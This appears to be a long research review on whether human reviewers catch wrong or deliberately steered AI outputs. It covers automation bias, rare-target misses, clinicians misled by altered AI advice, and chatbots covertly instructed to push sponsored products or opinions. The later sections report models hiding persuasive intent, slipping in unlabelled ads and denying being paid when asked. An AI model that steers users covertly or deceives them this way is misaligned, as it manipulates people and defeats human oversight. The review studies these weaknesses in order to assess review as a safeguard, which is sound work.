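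On the other side, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, people in some experiments did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. People also report more mind-wandering as a session goes on, and more varied tasks can improve their performance. One experiment found that performance declined under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load, which would reconcile the two accounts, but another experiment did not replicate this. Other theories reject the idea of a draining resource and propose that people gradually lose control of their attention, or that they keep weighing the task against more rewarding things they could do. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. That seems right for review work, where the same person can be bored by the two hundredth routine permission prompt and worn out by a long pull request in one afternoon.

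### Supervising an automated aid

Mackworth's participants had no automated help. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people an automated system that did most of the monitoring. Forty participants flew a simple computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. It sometimes failed to correct a fault, and the participant then had to notice and step in.

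The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the automation's failures, while those with variable reliability caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable. They could therefore see the failures, but when they had other work to do, they stopped looking at a system that behaved consistently.

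Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) followed this up by testing a single failure, which is closer to a reviewer's situation. More people noticed it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, both in a simple watching task and when they also had to fly the simulation. Those who had only the engine gauges to watch did equally well early and late.

A steered AI system would probably look to its users like automation with constant reliability. If it steers only a few important decisions, users get a long run of good outputs and few reminders to check.

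Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied aids that also raised alerts and recommended actions, measuring omission and commission errors separately. In *Automation Bias* (1998), 25 airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation failed in several ways without an alert, for example by loading the wrong altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures even though their displays showed the correct information. The simulator also gave a false engine-fire message that the other instruments contradicted, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. When asked about it later, pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, which is a good reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of what they checked.

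The pilot study had no comparison group working without an aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) added one in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, with 80 students on a simpler flight task. Everyone had gauges that were always correct, and half the students also had an aid that was usually correct. The results for the events that the aid got wrong were stark:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
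|---|---|---|
| Missed an event that the aid did not report | 41% | 3% |
| Followed a wrong recommendation from the aid | 65% | does not apply |

Both groups could see the same gauges, so the difference between 41% and 3% is a fairly clean measure of how the aid affected attention. The aid didn't necessarily make its users worse overall, since an aid that is right nearly all the time may prevent more errors than it causes. But the 41% applies to the cases where a human check is supposed to be useful.

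The same researchers found that students in two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, so there was no sign of the gain that two independent reviewers would bring. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent the bias. However, someone who has learned to question recommendations still gets no prompt to check when the aid makes no recommendation.

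Accountability had mixed results. Telling the airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the improvement, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students answerable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both omission and commission errors fell. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of overlooked information and a belief that the aid knew better. Accountability may work on students because they start with little at stake, while professional pilots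 already have a great deal.

### Rare targets

Rarity alone can also cause misses, even without an automated aid or a long watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

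Experiments have found that people still miss rare targets when they can correct their last answer, as Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Fleck and Mitroff had reported earlier, in 2007, that the effect disappeared when people could make this correction. Their result supported the explanation that people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and hit it by mistake when a target appears. If that were the cause, the effect would be limited to fast laboratory tasks and have little relevance to people who read documents.

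Lower alertness doesn't seem to explain why people miss rare targets more often either. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) had 44 students watch 35 disks that kept changing color and press a key whenever one turned green. Each student had one 15-minute session with 60 targets and another with 10, and they missed a larger share when targets were rare. A follow-up experiment added occasional flashes to measure alertness. The students again missed rare targets more often, but they were no less alert.

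People vary widely in how much their performance drops when targets are rare. Peltier and Becker asked 141 students to find a T among 24 similar shapes, with a T in either half of the displays or a tenth of them. The students' average score, the percentage of targets found minus the percentage of false alarms, was 56 with common targets and 40 with rare ones. Students who searched longer before giving up did much better on the rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). Peltier and Becker also cite an earlier study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. An average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a particular reviewer will perform, and a company that relies on one reviewer is taking some risk.

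The largest synthesis of this research is the July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with one of about 50%. The criterion was much stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because they subtracted the low-prevalence result from the 50% result. Sensitivity hardly differed (g = 0.13, CI −0.11 to 0.37).

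The statistic g expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, so −1.80 doesn't mean that c rose by 1.80. If c typically had a standard deviation of 0.3 across participants, it would have risen by about 0.54. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who started at c = 0, that would raise the miss rate from 23% to 42%, in line with the increases found in individual experiments.

The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 in g for each percentage point. This is a reason to expect a strong effect when bad outputs are very rare, but few of the experiments went below 1%, and most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show how far the criterion would move if 1 in 10,000 outputs were steered.

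The shift in radiologists and airport screeners was not reliably different from the shift in novices. This result gives an organization no reason to assume that its senior reviewers are immune, though it doesn't prove that experience is useless.

The results for the criterion show signs of publication bias. Shifts were larger in smaller studies (p = 0.013 in a standard test), as would happen if small studies with weak results tended to stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are a more likely explanation. They also point out that their prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall, is entirely below zero (−3.50 to −0.10). But that interval is calculated from the same published studies, so any bias in them would affect it too. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects they found. The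 direction of the shift is very unlikely to be wrong, since it was the same in so many experiments, but its average size could well be smaller than 1.80.

### When rarity makes people flag more

In some experiments rarity has had the opposite effect, and people have widened the category they were looking for. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more innocuous ones. The effect persisted even when people were warned about it or paid to resist it.

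A reviewer affected by this change would have a lower criterion and flag more outputs, including good ones. The result for research proposals is especially relevant here because people had to read a text and decide whether it was acceptable, which is much closer to a reviewer's job than finding a T.

Feedback seems to largely determine which way the criterion moves. Lyu and colleagues found in 2021 that people who judged items one at a time became more willing to report the rare category without feedback, and less willing when they received feedback after each answer. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" without feedback may begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for, while those who get feedback are repeatedly told that "no" was correct.

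In the meta-analysis, experiments that gave feedback after every trial showed a larger shift toward caution, by 0.97 in g (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence alone, because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses, and about one would be significant by chance even if there were no real effects. Direct experiments provide better evidence. When people looked for cancerous blood cells, feedback made both novices and experts more cautious about reporting rare targets, while without feedback neither group's criterion shifted significantly. Results were similar when people looked for road hazards. In these more realistic tasks, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect but did not reliably reverse it. Feedback summaries at the end of a block had no clear effect, but all the data on them came from one publication.

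Reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn about their misses, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how cautious reviewers become about flagging. But they probably do hear about false alarms, because a colleague has to follow up each flag and may be annoyed when it is wrong, which would tend to make them more cautious. How clearly the target is defined is likely to matter too. "Slanted", like "unethical" but unlike the letter T, has no sharp boundary, so a reviewer who hasn't seen a clear case for weeks might start to see slant in ordinary enthusiasm.

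### From visible targets to steered text

Participants in nearly all of these experiments knew what they were looking for and could confirm it by looking in the right place. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes how researchers use eye tracking to sort radiologists' misses into three kinds. In the first, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. In the second, the radiologist looks at it for less than about half a second, and in the third, examines it at length but dismisses it. Researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common. A slower, more careful look at the same image could therefore prevent many of these misses.

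Reading the bid summary more slowly wouldn't help the manager, because the summary omits supplier A's price increases. The search experiments are a better guide to steering that does leave traces in the text, such as lopsided wording.

The automation experiments come closer to the manager's problem, since the gauges gave students an independent way to catch the aid's mistakes. They suggest that giving the manager the bids wouldn't be enough. Students with an aid missed 41% of the events it didn't report, even though they could check a gauge at a glance and knew the gauges were always right. Reading two contracts takes an hour or more, so managers would presumably skip that check more often.

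What reviewers notice also depends on what they have been told to look for. Wolfe and colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla in a set of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for lung nodules. The gorilla was much larger than a nodule and visible in five successive images, but only four radiologists reported it. A reviewer checking a summary for false statements could similarly overlook that all the true statements favor the same supplier.

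## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

Many radiologists now work with AI systems that mark suspicious spots on a scan or propose a rating. The Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that US regulators have cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology. Several research teams have tested what happens when such advice is wrong. Their participants are professionals who judge material from their own field with the scan or the patient's history in front of them. They therefore resemble the manager reviewing bids more closely than the students who watched gauges did.

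The researchers show clinicians AI advice on cases with known answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong. Some teams write or alter the advice themselves. Others run a real AI system on old cases and include many that it got wrong, so participants see errors that nobody introduced deliberately.

If clinicians do worse with wrong AI advice than with right advice, part of the gap may come from the benefit of right advice. To find out whether wrong advice is worse than none, researchers also need clinicians to judge the same cases without AI advice.

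### Invented ratings for mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The rating helps doctors decide on the next step, which can range from waiting for the next routine screening to doing a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

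| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

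The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so their disagreement with the system was almost unrelated to whether it was wrong. If corrections count as detections and departures from right advice count as false alarms, d′ was roughly 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. This calculation slightly understates detection because it leaves out cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong rating but then chose another wrong one.

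Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggested ratings that were too high. They scored 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the more experienced groups. In a clinic, following a rating that is too high can lead to more tests for a healthy woman. The radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on, which may have been because they trusted the system more or because they had practiced the task.

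Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 these radiologists would have rated correctly without one. Some may have been hard cases, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%, especially since the inexperienced radiologists did about as well as the very experienced ones when the advice was right.

### Errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A language model's advice can include reasons, unlike a suggested rating, which is only a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

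The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, or 12.5 minutes per patient. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and their usual reference material. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning.

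Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received tampered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with tampered advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six patients, and both groups did equally well on the three with unaltered recommendations, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points before adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the altered advice would be even larger.

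The 20 hours of training didn't make the physicians immune to wrong advice, and we don't know whether it helped at all, because the trial had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap could come from missing the benefit of correct advice rather than from being misled. An earlier trial suggests that this part may be small. In that trial, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. If access to a good model adds so little, wrong advice probably caused most of the loss in the Pakistani trial. However, Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians finished recommendations, which may be easier to benefit from than a chatbot that the physician has to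 question.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

An AI system can give wrong advice by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the breast screening program of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that Lunit had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

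Eye tracking showed that in cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane takes the eye-tracking results as evidence that the readers searched less. But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them, although an overall fixation rate can't show whether they looked in the right place.

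The set also included 14 cancer-free mammograms that the system had wrongly marked. The share that readers wrongly flagged fell from 79% to 61% with the AI, although the marks might have been expected to cause more false alarms. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and only two did with the AI. The system had scored its marks 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and scores that low may have reassured the readers more than the marks worried them. Readers also flagged less in both sets of cases, which is consistent with a stricter criterion for flagging. The round with AI always came second, so familiarity with the images could have contributed to the decrease.

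In another experiment, false marks misled people, mainly beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. The radiologists read 20 scans with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. The system had put a false mark on ten of the scans. The radiologists didn't know how the researchers had chosen the scans, and before starting they saw five examples in which the system was right.

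Without the system's marks, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 judgments that there was no aneurysm at the places it wrongly marked. With the marks, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places, up from 9. The three moderately experienced radiologists were certain in 18 judgments without the marks and 14 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 both times.

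False marks are easier to deal with than missed findings because they show the radiologist where to look. A radiologist who recognizes a harmless loop in an artery can dismiss the mark in a few seconds. When the software misses an aneurysm, nothing directs the radiologist to it, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether participants were biased toward accepting such misses. Many of their participants assumed that the makers had tuned the software to overlook very little, and showed little concern about what it might have missed. In the cancer experiment, that attitude would have led to missed cancers.

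Radiologists can also be too ready to dismiss an AI system's flags. DOTmed, a medical equipment news site, reports on a Stockholm hospital where an AI system independently read mammograms alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that doctors recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% after a flag from a single radiologist. Per 1,000 flags, the AI's led to about 10 confirmed cancers and the radiologist's to about 5, even though doctors recalled only a third as many women after AI flags. The doctors may have been good at picking out the AI's best flags, or they may have dismissed real cancers. The researchers planned to follow the women over time to find out.

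### Plausible errors and hurried readers

The errors in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) come closest to steering. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with an AI system's ratings. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

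AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the altered rating before making their own judgment, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first judgment for it in 61 of 180 (34%). In his article on training, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. His own experiment gives that advice little support, though the two percentages measure slightly different things. When the altered rating came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%.

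In a third round, the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the image areas that had most influenced the AI, and both rates fell to between 17% and 18%. Practice may have contributed, because this round came last. Heatmaps may also help less against deliberate steering. If the researchers altered the ratings but not the heatmaps, any mismatch between the two could have revealed the change. Someone steering an AI system on purpose would try to make the explanation match the output.

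*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of time pressure. The 28 participants worked in pathology, more than half of them for over 15 years. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a working AI system. In each round, a countdown limited them to 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

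The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgments with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone was wrong when the AI was also wrong. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected a mistake.

The 7% is a share of all judgments made with AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start, so it is not the chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct judgment. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20 images, and participants working alone were right about 80% of the time on those five. Wrong advice could then have overturned 112 judgments, and the 38 would be 34% of them. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary a lot, and a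 person who repeats an estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the line without any advice.

Correct judgments became wrong in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. But with only 19 judgments in each group and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without (p = 0.017).

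Despite these errors, participants were more accurate with the AI than without it. Their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from a large number of cases, so a countdown on single images may not reproduce it. A pathologist with many cases can still choose which ones to hurry.

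### Whether the results apply to real clinics

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a clinic. It made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the Dratsch experiment and half of the recommendations in the tampered group of the physicians' trial, so the total harm would be much smaller in practice. If Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists received wrong advice in 1% of cases, their overall accuracy would fall only from 79.7% to 79.1%.

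However, the value of a human check depends on how often the reviewer catches an error when there is one. Experiments with frequent errors probably overstate this rate, because participants learn to be suspicious, whereas a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion a month has much less reason to check the next one. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and students with an AI system that was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants' trust in it fell during the study, although each judged just three examinations. In the flight simulations of the 1990s, people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant.

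False alarms, by contrast, really are common. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of people have an aneurysm, an AI system of typical accuracy would raise a false alarm in about 16% of all scans and correctly detect an aneurysm in fewer than 2%. Radiologists who use such a system every day learn that most of its marks are wrong, which may be why the doctors in Stockholm dismissed so many.

The small number of participants is a more serious problem, especially for claims about experience. The most experienced groups had five radiologists in the Dratsch experiment, three in the aneurysm experiment and two in the experiment with altered ratings. Ten people are too few to settle whether seniority protects against wrong advice. The results for these groups in the Dratsch and altered-ratings experiments suggest that it helps but doesn't protect fully, and the unmoved readers in the aneurysm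 experiment had only false marks to resist. In the pathology experiment, participants with more experience gave the AI's estimates less weight, which supports the idea that experience helps.

People may also be less careful when nothing depends on their answers. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments on AI advice across many fields. Much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three experiments with experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker automation bias, and four others with such experts found none. The survey divides nine studies with automation bias into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. Its explanation is still plausible, since a person paid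 per task has an incentive to accept the AI's answer and move on.

This objection applies only partly to the clinical experiments. Breast radiologists who rate mammograms are doing their own work, and they still followed wrong advice. But no patient could be harmed in the experiments. In a real clinic, responsibility for patients might make doctors more careful, but it can also make them more likely to follow the AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's marks for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues suspect that their participants searched more thoroughly than usual, because they were told to look for aneurysms and had no waiting list to get through.

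An experiment that lasts a few hours also can't show how years of AI use affect a clinician's own skill. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so some other change between the two periods may explain the drop. If the cause was loss of skill, reviewers would become less able to catch the AI's errors the longer they worked with it.

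### Why AI support can still improve care

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest trial of AI in breast screening. About 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support, in which the AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both had a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

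If radiologists had routinely overlooked cancers that the AI missed, doctors should have diagnosed more cancers between screening rounds in the AI group than in the standard group. They diagnosed 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, so the trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers but not a small one.

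These results are compatible with the experiments because the trial averaged over all cases, while the experiments concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong. Imagine 1,000 cancers, of which the AI marks 900 and misses 100. Radiologists working alone find 669 of the 900 and 71 of the 100, for a total of 740. With the AI, its marks help them find 765 of the 900, but they find only 39 of the 100 it missed, for a total of 804. Their detection rate rises from 74% to about 80% even though they catch little more than half as many of the AI's misses. Only the 71 and the 39 come from an experiment, by Taib and colleagues; the other numbers are made up to give totals like those in the Swedish trial.

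Radiologists' eye movements suggest how the gain and the loss could have the same cause. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that in a 2025 experiment led by Gommers, radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas the AI marked and less at the rest of the breast. Gommers told DOTmed that low suspicion scores seemed to reassure the radiologists, so they moved through normal cases more quickly. They identified cancer more accurately with AI, although their average detection rate, false alarm rate and time per case did not change measurably. Concentrating on the marked areas should help when the marks are in the right place, but it probably makes radiologists less likely to notice when they aren't.

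Sánchez rates the benefits of AI in detection tasks as demonstrated but the harms of wrong advice only as signals, because the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies. That summary is fair for a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system, but less useful for judging human review as a safeguard against steering, because a good average can hide rare failures. Suppose someone tampered with the AI in the imaginary example so that it left one cancer in a hundred unmarked, and radiologists found 39% of those cancers instead of the 85% they would have found with the marks. The overall detection rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. In the Swedish trial, the confidence interval for the AI group's detection rate was nearly eight points wide, so a trial of that size would be very unlikely to reveal the tampering.

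## Experiments in which AI advice was steered on purpose

In the clinical experiments, researchers altered the advice themselves, for example by moving a rating up or down one category. A language model told which outcome to favor can itself choose what to praise, what to play down and how hard to push, and can adapt to each person's replies. Several teams have given models such instructions and measured how people's choices or opinions changed. Most of the participants had no reason to suspect that the model was steering them.

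### A bookshop with sponsored titles

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and secretly marked them as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of January 2026, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

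For one of these groups, the chatbot also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For another, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third group got the same persuasive chatbot, along with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. For the last group, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice. Each group had about 400 people, and the median participant took 11 minutes.

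Afterward, participants answered a survey about whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favored.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
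| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | at least 35% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The composite score combines noticing the bias with naming the right books. People who reported bias scored the share of their named books that really were sponsored, and everyone else scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias and got 68.0% right. People therefore failed mainly because they noticed nothing, and those who did notice could usually tell which books the chatbot was pushing. (The approximate figures in the table follow from the composite scores. In the group with labels, at least 35% must have reported bias for the score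 to reach 35.1%.)

About 10% of participants reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, which is the closest this experiment comes to a false alarm rate. Measured against that 10%, participants had a d′ of about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion, where 0 means guessing. The true values may be somewhat higher, because the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first, which is a mild form of steering, so some of the 10% were right.

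With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments.

The experiment fits the definition of steering imperfectly, though, because a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a bad choice. The software picked sponsored titles at random, so they should have been as good as the others on average. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third in every group kept the book. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored and offered the choice again, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, meaning roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. The rest seem to have liked the book well enough, or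 not to have minded how they came to choose it.

The shoppers also had little to check the chatbot against. The researchers had asked them not to look up books on the web, and the models seldom made claims that shoppers could disprove using the catalog. To detect the steering, they mostly had to notice that the chatbot treated the books unevenly.

### Seeing the brand but not the advertisement

People can notice what an AI system is promoting without realizing it is being promoted. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot to help with everyday tasks such as meal plans and cover letters, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about two thirds of the participants, the chatbot mentioned a product in every reply where one was even remotely relevant, which came to nearly eight mentions per conversation.

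In these groups, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising (the study doesn't give an exact share). One participant noticed two online course providers but "never felt it was sponsored", and assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular. Half of the participants in the advertising groups also had a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advertisement. About half of them said they hadn't noticed it.

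With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, participants who got unlabeled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than participants who got none. Some participants mistook the product links for references. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin, also report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) that people found the replies with advertisements friendlier. If steering generally had this effect, a reviewer who relied on impressions would have a negative d′, meaning they would flag steered replies less often than unsteered ones.

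Asking the system whether its output is steered isn't a reliable check either. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The manager in the bid example could be misled in the same way by asking the assistant whether its summary was fair to both suppliers.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

A writing assistant can steer its user by suggesting how to finish a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a thousand of them had an assistant, based on the now outdated GPT-3, that the researchers had secretly set to argue one side. These people were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote alone.

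The steering was fairly blatant, since 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Yet only 10% of participants noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their own opinion, and 30% did when the suggestions opposed it. A manager who already prefers supplier A would probably be less likely than other managers to notice that a summary favors A.

Hurried writers followed the assistant more, but it clearly affected slower writers too. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The assistant shifted scores by 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the hurried ones may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about the topic.

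Several of the same researchers published a larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing. In the second, they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions.

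In the first experiment, people's opinions moved nearly half a point toward the assistant's side on a five-point scale. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". So at most about a quarter noticed the bias, and the share may be smaller, because some people in that quarter may have been undecided or disliked the suggestions for another reason.

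Around 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. In the second experiment, telling participants that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. A reviewer who rejects a steered summary could still end up with a better opinion of supplier A, which may affect how they judge the corrected version.

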